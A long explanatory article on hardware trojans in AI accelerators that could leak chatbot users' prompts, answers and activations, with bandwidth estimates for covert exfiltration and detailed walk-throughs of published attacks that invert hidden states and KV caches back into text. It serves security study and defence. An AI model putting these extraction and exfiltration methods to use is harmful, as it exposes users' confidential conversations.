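# Hardware trojans that leak AI users' prompts, outputs and activations during inference

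## What does an AI chip see of a user's request, and what is a hardware trojan?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design, fabrication or packaging. The finished chip does its normal job but also something its buyer didn't ask for. Researchers have long studied trojans in ordinary processors and encryption chips. More recently they have begun studying them in accelerators, the chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centres use accelerators for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. The models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants.

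A thief with a trojan in such a chip might want the model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that training produces. The thief might also want users' prompts, the model's outputs, and its activations, which are all the numbers it computes while processing a request. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists both parameters (which include weights) and activations among the things that make accelerators attractive targets. A trojan could take user data only if that data reaches the chip in readable form.

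### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft contract into a chatbot and asks which clauses are risky. The browser encrypts the message and sends it over HTTPS, the standard protection for web traffic, so anyone who intercepts it can't read it. At the provider's end of the connection, software decrypts the message and holds it in the server's main memory as plain text. In an ordinary set-up, the infrastructure operator can read anything in that memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which was written for a service that tries to prevent such access.

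Before the accelerator does any work, the server's ordinary processor splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* explains that in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, the process that handles the web connection also splits the text into tokens, and the GPU receives batches of numbers.

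Anyone who has the table can turn the list of integers back into the contract, down to the commas. The list isn't encrypted, because there is no key. The same table serves every user and every request, and developers of open-weight models publish it along with the model. The integers typically reach the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat unencrypted PCIe traffic as a separate weak point and cite an attack that extracts entire neural networks from it, given physical access to the machine.

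The accelerator handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. BentoML's *How does LLM inference work* explains that the chip replaces each token number with a vector and passes the vectors through the model's layers in order. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer also computes a "key" and a "value" vector for each token, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The chip stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

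The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. At each step, the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the serving software uses those scores to pick one. vLLM does this on the GPU. The token's number goes back to the server's processor, which turns it into text, encrypts it and sends it to the lawyer's browser. The number also goes back into the model as the input for the next step, until the model produces a stop token. A circuit that could read only the incoming token numbers would therefore still get nearly all of both sides of the conversation.

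Nothing in this loop requires the data to be encrypted, and the chip needs it unencrypted to do ordinary arithmetic on it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that prompts, weights and intermediate activations all pass through GPU memory. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical language-model accelerator in more detail. The accelerator has compute units, small fast memories on the chip for activations and KV cache, engines that move data to and from the larger memory, an internal network, and a control unit. The paper lists the KV cache, "containing user prompts and contextual information", as something the designer must keep confidential.

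Input and output token numbers are effectively the text. Hidden states and the KV cache are computed from the text, and recovering words from them takes a further step called inversion, which may fail.

The KV cache also tends to stay in memory after the request ends. The system can reuse the stored keys and values if a later prompt starts with the same tokens, as when the next turn of a long chat repeats everything before it. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied a year of traffic on a commercial platform and found that most requests could reuse either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, and that much of the reuse happened within short intervals. A provider therefore has good reason to keep the lawyer's contract in memory for a while after sending the answer.

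Confidential computing uses hardware-enforced isolation to hide data in use from the machine's operator, but it does not protect that data from a trojan in the GPU, because the design trusts the GPU. In the system that Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes, the processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU first prove their identities with keys burnt in at manufacture, and the system decrypts prompts only inside the protected area. Cohere also places the GPU inside its trust boundary.

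Fully homomorphic encryption lets a chip, in principle, compute on data it cannot read. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on neural-network accelerators and defences against them, explains why few people use it. Every operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the step that clears it takes from several seconds to several minutes and can account for up to 95% of the running time. That is too slow for a chatbot that has to produce dozens of tokens a second.

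### Many chips, many users

The lawyer's request does not normally have a chip to itself, and one chip does not normally have the whole request. Large models need more memory than a single accelerator offers, so providers divide the work. vLLM supports four ways of doing it, and they matter here because each puts different data in front of a given chip:

- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices inside each layer into slices. Every chip in the group works on every token, and each usually ends up with the full hidden states but only a share of the KV cache.
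- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. The first chip needs the token numbers and the last one produces the scores. A chip in the middle needs only hidden states.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks ("experts"). A chip computes the experts' part only for tokens that go to the experts it holds.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model side by side, each serving different requests.

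Providers combine these, so a compromised chip could hold the conversation verbatim or only intermediate numbers, depending on its position.

Each chip also processes requests from many users at once, because serving software groups waiting requests into batches. Mintlify's *Model execution* notes that one batch can mix prompts in prefill with answers halfway through decode. At any moment, the chip's memory holds parts of many users' conversations, and the mix changes from step to step as some requests finish and others join.

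Load balancing scatters a user's requests further. Nixon and colleagues report that, on the platform they studied, sending related requests to the same machine makes better use of the cache, while spreading them out keeps any one machine from becoming overloaded. Where spreading takes priority, a single chip processes data from many users but doesn't receive any user's full history.

The chip also doesn't normally receive users' identities. Names, accounts and payment details stay in the front-end software because the arithmetic doesn't need them. The records that Nixon and colleagues released list an anonymised user identifier with the time, model and token counts of each request, but those are the platform's records, and an attacker inside the accelerator would not have them. The attacker would have the text, which often identifies its author anyway, for example through the parties named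 in a contract or the signature on an email.

### What a trojan consists of, and who could plant one

Lee and colleagues divide a trojan into a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does, such as leaking information, corrupting results or draining a battery. Most designs in the research literature use a rare trigger, such as an unusual input value, because testers have nothing to notice if the trojan is never activated during testing.

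That reasoning fits sabotage better than spying. A saboteur may need the trojan for only a moment, whereas someone collecting conversations wants it running for months. But a payload that only copies data leaves the model's answers correct, so a test that compares answers would miss it even while it was active. The spy still has to get the copied data out of the building. User data has had less attention than other targets. Most of the accelerator payloads in the survey by Lee and colleagues alter what the network computes, and the one they single out as a threat to confidentiality leaks weights.

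Many parties handle a modern chip before it reaches a server rack. The table draws on Lee and colleagues, Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* by Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026).

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company's own engineers; makers of the design software | The code or layout that describes the circuit |
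| Licensed circuit blocks | Outside firms that sell ready-made parts of a design | The block they supply |
| Hand-off to the factory | Anyone who intercepts the files or breaks into the submission system | The layout files |
| Fabrication | Staff of the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip | Photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits), chemical doping, metal wiring |
| Packaging, testing and assembly | Packaging firms and board makers | The package or the board around it; a counterfeit in place of the real part |

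Some of these openings are easier to use than others. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a researcher named Hicks argues that design is the weak point because it resembles software. Slipping a trojan into a circuit block or a piece of design code is much easier, Hicks says, than adding one at the foundry, where it is harder to make it both stealthy and controllable. Dorschel and colleagues make the factory route seem less difficult. Their attacker replaces one standard logic cell with another from the same library, and they argue that a single person with access to the files could do it, without a conspiracy across the plant. In all four generations of chip technology they examined, they found cells with different functions that look the same, or nearly the same, under an electron microscope. However, they demonstrated a backdoor in a small processor core, which is very different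 from a circuit that picks out conversations in a data-centre GPU and sends them somewhere.

The stage also affects how many chips carry the trojan. A change to the design or the masks is copied into every chip made from them, including those the spy has no interest in, and anyone who inspects one closely might find it. A swap at packaging can be limited to one customer. Either way, as Dorschel and colleagues stress, nobody can patch out the circuit afterwards.

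A side channel leaks data by accident. Every chip's power draw, radio emissions and sometimes timing vary slightly with the data it is processing, and a patient observer can learn something from those variations. A trojan leaks data deliberately, through a hidden path called a covert channel. The two kinds of channel can share a medium, since a trojan could vary a chip's power draw on purpose. Lee and colleagues report that side-channel attacks have recovered user inputs only in simple cases, such as the outline of a handwritten digit, partly because an accelerator runs so many calculations in parallel that their signals blur together. A trojan can avoid this problem by connecting directly to the wires that carry the data.

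As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan of this kind in a data-centre accelerator. Recent coverage of insecure AI hardware concerns other problems. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) leads with memory faults in GPUs, ways around server firmware protections, and counterfeit chips in the supply chain. The counterfeits are the closest to a trojan because they suggest that a swapped part can reach a buyer, but a fake chip is not evidence of a circuit that leaks data. In October, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on research into corrupting a model's answers through its hardware. On the same day, the security company Eclypsium published *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), about a demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's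 reasoning. Both articles describe what researchers can do rather than the discovery of actual spying.

Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, noted a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" for chips of all kinds, and attributed it partly to the difficulty of detecting a well-made backdoor. That may be right, but there would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had tried to plant one. It is therefore unclear how reassuring the lack of cases is.

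### A stock and a flow

A model has one set of weights, which stays fixed during inference. A thief needs nearly all of it, so stealing half is mostly a waste of effort. Lee and colleagues describe defences that encrypt only a few important weights, on the grounds that a thief who lacks those few cannot rebuild a model that performs comparably. "Nearly all" is not an exact threshold, because further training might recover some of the lost performance.

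User data arrives continuously, and any piece of it can be valuable. A thief who gets the lawyer's contract has something useful even if they miss the next ten thousand requests. Over a year, the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, or about 17 million a day, with 35.8 trillion tokens of input and 2.5 trillion of output. The average request therefore had roughly 5,800 tokens of input and 410 of output, a tiny amount of data next to the weights of a large model. Much of the input is presumably repetition, since chats and coding tools keep resending the same context, so there is less new text than the totals suggest.

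By those averages, prompts contain about fourteen tokens for every output token. They include the material users bring, such as documents, source code and earlier messages. Outputs are shorter and often reveal what the user wanted. Activations are far larger than either, with a long vector for each token at each layer, and they need inversion before anyone can read them. A spy would have little reason to choose them if token numbers were available, but a chip in the middle of a pipeline may have only activations.

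User data is harder to steal than weights in some ways. A chip reads the same weights repeatedly, so a trojan that misses some can copy them on a later pass, and it can spread the theft over months if the developer doesn't replace the model in the meantime. A conversation passes through only once, though parts of it may stay in the cache for a while. An attacker who wants user data can settle for a small share of it, but the trojan has to copy that share as it passes through, then either send it out promptly or store it on the chip.

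## How much data would have to leave the chip?

Whether a trojan could keep up with that stream depends mostly on the form in which it copies a conversation. It could send out the lawyer's contract as a list of token numbers, as compressed text, or as the much bulkier numbers that the model computes from it. The largest form takes roughly a million times as much data as the smallest.

### Bits per token

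The number of bits needed for a token number is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary's size. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) used LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token number takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 17.0 bits. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose 201,088 tokens need 17.6 bits each. The calculations below use 17.6 bits and are all estimates, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

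By the usual rule of thumb, a token of English represents about four bytes of text, or 32 bits, so the token list is a little over half the size of the text. Good compression shrinks it much further. A language model can compress text by using few bits for the words it rates as likely and more for the unlikely ones. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 models compress text published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best model in the main results, Gemma-4-31B, compressed text to 6.0% of its original size, averaged over 14 kinds of text. The figure was 7.5% for news, 9.2% for English fiction and 3.2% for C++ code. At four bytes a token, the average works out to about 2 bits a token, and fiction to nearly 3.

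A trojan could hardly get that low. The percentages leave out the size of the compressor, which in this case has 31 billion parameters. Even the smallest model in the main results, which needs about 3 bits per token, has half a billion parameters, too many to hide in the unused area of a chip. Roughly 2 to 3 bits per token is the best that public models can do without losing any text, and a real trojan would need somewhere between that and 17.6 bits.

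A spy who didn't need the exact words could in theory get by with less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a small model that improves its own answer by asking a stronger model yes/no questions. With ten bits or fewer, it closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. But the small model starts with its own draft answer, which a spy who hasn't seen the prompt wouldn't have, so the result is weak evidence about stealing a stranger's conversation.

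Leaking activations would take more data than leaking text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the routing trace records which experts handled each token at each layer. gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts at each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so recording the choice takes 15.1 bits a layer, or 363 bits a token. The model uses some combinations much more than others, and accounting for how often each one came up reduced Nuriyev and Kulp's total to 206 bits. They note that this still overstates the information in the trace, because choices at different layers are correlated.

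A hidden state is larger still. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it has 2,048 values for each token at each of the model's 16 layers. At 16 bits per value, the hidden state for one token at one layer takes 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as many as the token number. In the set-up that Alhalawani and colleagues used, the last step of the calculation stores these values in 8 bits, which halves that figure. Larger models generally have wider hidden states, which increases the number of bits.

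The KV cache holds data for every layer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the cache of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. That is 35 kilobytes, or 280,000 bits, per token. Kimi's cache is small by design, because the model stores one compressed vector in place of full keys and values. Nixon and colleagues put the cache of another model, MiniMax-M2.5, at about 27 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, nearly eight times as much per token.

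The table's last column applies each figure to the average request on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied (about 6,260 tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer).

| What the trojan copies | Bits per token | Size relative to token number | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, compressed by the best public models | 2–3 | about 1/7 | 2 kB |
| Token number | 17–18 | 1 | 14 kB |
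| Routing trace (gpt-oss-20b) | 206–363 | 12–21 | 160–280 kB |
| Hidden state at one layer (LLaMA-3.2-1B) | 32,768 | 1,900 | 26 MB |
| KV cache (Kimi K2.6) | 280,000 | 16,000 | 220 MB |
| KV cache (MiniMax-M2.5) | 2.2 million | 120,000 | 1.7 GB |

The spy learns nothing new about the user from this extra data. The model computes its activations from the tokens by fixed rules, so anyone with the same weights can recompute them from the token list, apart from small rounding differences. Sending the activations would be worthwhile only from a chip that doesn't have the token numbers, such as one in the middle of a pipeline. Nixon and colleagues calculate that even the provider would need 2.7 seconds to send the 27-gigabyte cache from one machine to another over a link that carries 10 gigabytes a second. A hidden channel of one megabit a second would need two and a half days to send the cache,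 but less than two seconds to send the 100,000 token numbers.

### A year of traffic, in bytes

The platform's records from April 2025 to April 2026 cover 38.3 trillion tokens of input and output. Stored as raw token IDs, those tokens would take up about 84 terabytes, which would fit on four large hard drives.

A set of model weights is smaller than the year of conversations. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes if each takes half a byte, as Epoch AI assumes. A model of the same size stored at one byte per weight takes up a terabyte. The year of conversations is 84 times the size of that one-terabyte model, so stealing all of it would be harder than stealing the weights.

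A small share would be enough, though. One terabyte of token numbers holds about 72 million average requests, the number this platform handled in a little over four days.

Lengths varied widely around the average. Prompts ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a long tail above that, and most answers had between 10 and 1,000 tokens. The monthly median answer length fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100 over the year. A short question and answer totaling 200 tokens takes less than half a kilobyte, while a prompt with 100,000 tokens of source code takes 220 kilobytes.

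### How much text passes through one chip

A trojan has to handle only the traffic through its own chip, not the whole platform's. Public benchmarks give an idea of how much that is. The best known is MLPerf, which published its version 6.1 inference results in September 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the company's own entries. In a test that requires fast replies from DeepSeek-R1, 288 GB300 chips together produced just over 2 million tokens a second, or about 7,000 each. The newer Vera Rubin chips produced about 16,300 each in a preview entry. Encoded as token ID numbers, those outputs come to 124 and 287 kilobits a second per chip.

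Chips produce far fewer tokens when the work is harder. NVIDIA (2026) also reported results for a newer benchmark built from long, multi-step coding and office tasks done by AI agents. In provisional results, 32 Vera Rubin chips serving the large model Kimi K3 produced 41,414 tokens a second, or about 1,300 each. The GB300 chips in the same comparison produced 46 each. NVIDIA chose a setting in which every user gets at least 50 tokens a second, so the older chips could presumably produce more if users accepted slower responses. At 46 tokens a second, a chip's output is only about 800 bits a second, so even a very slow covert channel could carry all of it.

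These figures cover only what the model writes. An estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, makes it possible to include the input too. Epoch modelled a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6 and adjusted its calculations to fit 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. It estimated that the rack would produce 400,000 output tokens a second, assuming 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. That is about 5,600 output tokens a second for each chip, or 50,000 tokens a second with the input included. Encoded as token numbers, the combined input and output would take 0.88 megabits a second, or 9.5 gigabytes a day. That rate is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

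The estimate could be too high, because Epoch AI assumes the chips run at full capacity around the clock, whereas Nixon and colleagues found that real traffic drops at night and at weekends. It could also be too low, because it divides a rack's output equally among 72 chips, and a chip can handle more tokens than its equal share. Under tensor parallelism, every chip in a group works on every token, so a chip in a group of eight would handle eight times its share.

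### What a slow channel could carry

Two formulas turn these volumes into a comparison between stealing weights and stealing conversations. Let C be the capacity of the covert channel in bits per second. Weights of total size S, in bits, take a time

T = S / C

to leave the chip. For user data there is no finishing time, so the useful quantity is the share of the flow that gets out. If r tokens pass through the chip each second and the trojan spends b bits on each, the share is

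f = min(1, C / (r × b)).

The product r × b is the rate at which new data arrives. When the channel is faster than that, the trojan can send everything, and the "min" keeps the share f from going above 1. Halving the capacity doubles T. If the channel is slower than r × b, halving the capacity also halves f, but the spy still gets some complete conversations from the first day.

The table uses one terabyte of weights, 17.6 bits per token, and Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 tokens a second. The three channel capacities are round numbers chosen to span a wide range, not measurements of real channels.

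| Channel capacity | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Average requests sent per day | Share of one chip's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 250,000 years | 0.8 | 1 part in 880,000 |
| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | 780 | 1 part in 880 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | all of them (about 690,000) | everything |

At one bit a second, a trojan would take 31 hours to send an average request, and it would have to store its copy somewhere on the chip in the meantime. A short exchange of 200 tokens would take an hour. Sending only the answer would cut the time for an average request to two hours. A spy could therefore steal a very small amount of user data at this rate, but someone trying to steal the model's weights would have no prospect of ever finishing.

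The gap between stealing weights and spying on requests is widest around one kilobit a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take two and a half centuries to leak, far longer than any model stays in use. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the DeepSeek models that dominated traffic in the first months had lost much of their share to newer models by the end of the year. Leaking the terabyte within a year would take about 250 kilobits a second. A spy with one kilobit a second would collect 780 requests a day, or about 285,000 in a year.

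At one megabit a second, spying on users has lost most of its advantage over stealing the model's weights. A trojan could leak everything that passes through the chip, but it could also leak the weights in only about three months, or half that for a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

The table assumes that only one chip carries the trojan. If 10,000 chips each had a channel of one kilobit a second, and each sent a different part of the weights, they could deliver the terabyte in a little over nine days. They could instead deliver 7.8 million requests a day. So the 250-year figure is reassuring only if the trojan is rare, or if the chips can't coordinate to send different parts. Someone would also have to collect the signals from 10,000 places, and a provider's limits on outgoing traffic might disrupt the transfer long before it finished.

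A spy who can reach only hidden states has to send far more data. At one kilobit a second, the hidden-state vector for a single token of LLaMA-3.2-1B takes 33 seconds to send, and an average request takes more than two days. Even one megabit a second would carry only about 420 requests a day, fewer than one kilobit a second could carry if the requests were sent as token numbers.

The formula for f uses an average rate, but real traffic comes in bursts. A trojan with little storage loses data at busy times and has nothing to send at quiet ones, so when its capacity is close to the average flow, the true share is lower than the formula gives. The formula also treats all tokens alike, but to get anything useful the trojan has to take continuous stretches of text, such as one complete request out of every 880, because every 880th token from all requests would be gibberish.

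### Why there is less new text than the token counts suggest

Resent context can inflate the token count several times over. Suppose the lawyer's first message, including the contract, is 8,000 tokens, each further round adds 500 tokens of answer and new question, and the chat program resends the whole conversation each time. Over ten questions, the model receives 102,500 tokens of input. The tenth prompt contains everything in the other nine and is only 12,500 tokens long, so the total overstates the amount of distinct input about eightfold.

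The effect is much stronger with AI agents, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task and send its growing history each time. In the agent benchmark that NVIDIA reported on, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A session that grew steadily at that rate would send about 34.5 million tokens of input for 200,000 tokens of distinct text. Real sessions are less regular, and few in the benchmark reached 300 responses. Still, the pattern is consistent with *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which reports that over 95% of context came from the cache in its own benchmark of coding agents. The paper also says that this kind of work now dominates inference traffic.

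Reuse was less even on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, where most users showed little of it and a smaller group showed a great deal. Short prompts tended to repeat earlier ones, as the next message in a chat does, while long prompts were more often new. 99% of reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request. About half of all follow-up requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to type, which suggests that software sent them.

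The reduction from 84 terabytes depends on how much of the input was repetition. If half was, about 45 terabytes of new text would remain. If 95% was, as in the coding benchmark, about 9.5 terabytes would remain, and more than half of that would be the models' own answers. The true share on this platform was probably well below 95%, since long prompts make up so much of the volume and repeat less. A year of conversations from more than 300,000 users would shrink to about 1.3 terabytes, the size of one large model's weights, only with near-total repetition and the best available compression.

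A trojan would get much of this saving without having to recognise repeats, because the chip skips the prefill work for tokens already in the cache and processes only the new ones. If 95% of input came from the cache, the average request would involve about 700 new tokens instead of 6,260, and a channel of one kilobit a second could carry the new tokens from nearly 7,000 requests a day.

Those would be fragments, however. A trojan that missed the lawyer's first message might send out a request to tighten clause 7, and the new wording, without the contract they belong to. But if the cached copy of the conversation had expired, or load balancing sent the next message to a machine without one, the chips there would have to process the whole conversation again. A trojan in one of those chips could then copy the contract along with the latest question.

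## Can intermediate activations be turned back into the user's words?

A chip in the middle of a pipeline receives one vector per token from the previous chip and sends new vectors to the next. It never receives the token numbers themselves, so to read a lawyer's contract, for example, a spy with a trojan in that chip would have to reconstruct the words from the vectors.

Most research on reconstructing prompts from intermediate activations concerns split inference, in which the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends only hidden states to a server, so that the server never sees the text. Researchers have tested whether this protects users by trying to reconstruct the prompt from what the server receives. A trojan in a mid-pipeline chip would have the same kind of data, as would someone who recovered hidden states from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

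Words are easy to recover from activations captured before the first layer. At that point, each token is represented by its embedding, a vector taken from a table. Developers of open-weight models publish this table, so an attacker only has to find the row closest to the captured vector. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) calls this lookup extremely effective because the rows point in nearly unrelated directions. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the table alone is no longer enough.

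### Different prompts give different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts essentially never produce the same hidden state in a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. If they did, nobody could tell from the hidden state which prompt the user had typed. The result holds even though some steps inside a transformer discard information. Normalization, for example, gives nearly the same result for a vector and for its double.

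Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Draw the starting parameters at random from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

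For two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters, θ. The model's components are all real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them near any point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a line has no area. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the prompts by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final hidden state. Training doesn't make the states coincide either, because a gradient step can't map a region of parameter space that has volume onto a set that has none.

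The assumptions are realistic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and all use real-analytic activation functions. Someone could still build a counterexample by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, while chips store rounded ones. At 16 bits per value, a hidden state of LLaMA-3.2-1B has as many bits as about 1,900 token IDs. For prompts longer than that, there are more possible prompts than possible final states, so some prompts must share a state. But most of those prompts are gibberish, and the practical attacks use the hidden state at every position, so rounding weakens the theorem more than it protects users.

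The experimental results favor an attacker because different prompts produced different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same at any layer of any model they tested. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same for LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

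### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

The hidden state at any position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so an attacker can recover the prompt from left to right. Nikolaou and colleagues call their algorithm for this SIPIT. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, a, b and c, the user has typed "a b", and the attacker has captured both hidden states from one layer.

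1. The attacker runs a, b and c separately through a copy of the model, up to the same layer. Only a gives the first captured state, so the first token is a.
2. Keeping a in place, the attacker runs "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" gives the second captured state, so the second token is b.
3. With a longer prompt, the attacker would carry on in the same way until the captured states ran out.

This takes at most six tests, while trying every two-token prompt would take nine. The saving grows quickly with prompt length. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the attacker needs at most T × |V| tests instead of |V|^T. With Llama's vocabulary and a ten-token prompt, that is about 1.3 million tests instead of roughly 10^51.

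SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position of a layer and a copy of the model up to that layer. According to the theorem, the last position's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

The full algorithm calculates which change to the current guess would reduce the mismatch, then tries the tokens closest to that adjusted guess first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, it got every token right and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it tested only about 270 candidates per token, but a ten-token prompt still took nine minutes. At that pace, recovering the average request on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied would take one GPU four days.

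The attacker can also tell when a reconstruction has gone wrong, even without the original prompt to compare it with. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method related to SIPIT on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch between the captured and recomputed states jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction. Most of the errors were in common function words, which a reader could often fill in.

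### Longer prompts and larger models

Contracts are much longer than ten tokens, and one way to speed up recovery is to solve for all the tokens at once. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with random embeddings at every position and adjust them together until the model reproduces the captured states. They then replace each embedding with the nearest real token. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, precision and recall were both above 98%, so the attack found nearly every original token and added few false ones. Recall fell to 92% on the smallest Falcon3 model. The prompts averaged 36 tokens for general questions and 112 for patients' questions to doctors.

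This approach becomes unstable deeper in the model because the calculated adjustments become enormous. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, stabilized it by describing each unknown embedding as a combination of a few thousand fixed directions and limiting how much of each the search could use. They attacked layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

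The longest prompt was a medical query of 4,112 tokens, which the attack recovered with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100 (F1 combines token precision and recall). On the 25 longest prompts in each dataset, the best settings averaged 97 to 98 for the two medical datasets and 92 to 95 for the two coding ones. None of these long reconstructions was perfect. In one 384-token message about a family dispute, the attack confused "friend" with "boyfriend" and inserted some stray fragments, but the story was easy to follow. That would be good enough for a spy who wants to know what a contract says, but it might not be for one who wants a password, since one wrong token can make the password useless.

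Other models were easier to attack. With their better settings, Dong and colleagues exactly recovered at least half of the long coding prompts given to Qwen2.5-Coder. The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

All these attacks use the model's weights. Dong and colleagues tried two ways of managing without them:

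- Many deployed models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker can train the public model to imitate the target and then invert the imitation. Against a medical version of Llama-3, the best F1 score was 43 on mental-health prompts and 30 on coding prompts.
- An attacker can treat hidden states as a foreign language and train a translation model on pairs of known texts and their states. With about 9,500 general prompts as training data, this scored 91 on mental-health prompts from the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 60 on coding prompts. The authors put the gap down to the training data, which had little in common with the coding prompts.

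*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) combines these ideas. A trained decoder turns each activation into a shortlist of likely tokens, and a search keeps the guesses whose recomputed activations match the captured ones. This could help with mix-ups such as "friend" and "boyfriend", where the right token was close to the top of the list. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the model's answers as well as the prompts. Answers are vulnerable because each output token goes back into the model and produces its own hidden states.

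### Reading the KV cache

The KV cache gives an attacker more time because it can stay in memory after the request ends. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to turn it back into text in *Shadow in the Cache*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They assume that the attacker has the cache and the model's weights. They tested the attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, that scrambles the cache.

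The first attack is algebraic. Leaving out a known rotation that marks the token's position, a layer computes a token's key k by multiplying its input vector x by a fixed matrix W:

k = x W, so x = k W⁻¹

An attacker who knows k and W can solve for x only if W has an inverse, which requires W to be square. W is square in older models such as LLaMA-7B, where the attack recovered prompts almost perfectly from the first layer. Most newer models use smaller keys and values to save memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, W turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so the attacker has 1,024 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions.

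Even if W is invertible, inverting it helps the attacker only at the first layer, where x is the token's embedding. In later layers, x is another hidden state that the attacker still has to invert. The reconstructions from those layers scored about 0.1 or less on a scale where 1 indicates the same meaning as the original.

Among the newer models, the attack worked only on the first layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of its matrix relative to the size of its hidden states. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack failed on LLaMA-3.2-3B even though that model shrinks its keys less (to a third of the input size, rather than a quarter).

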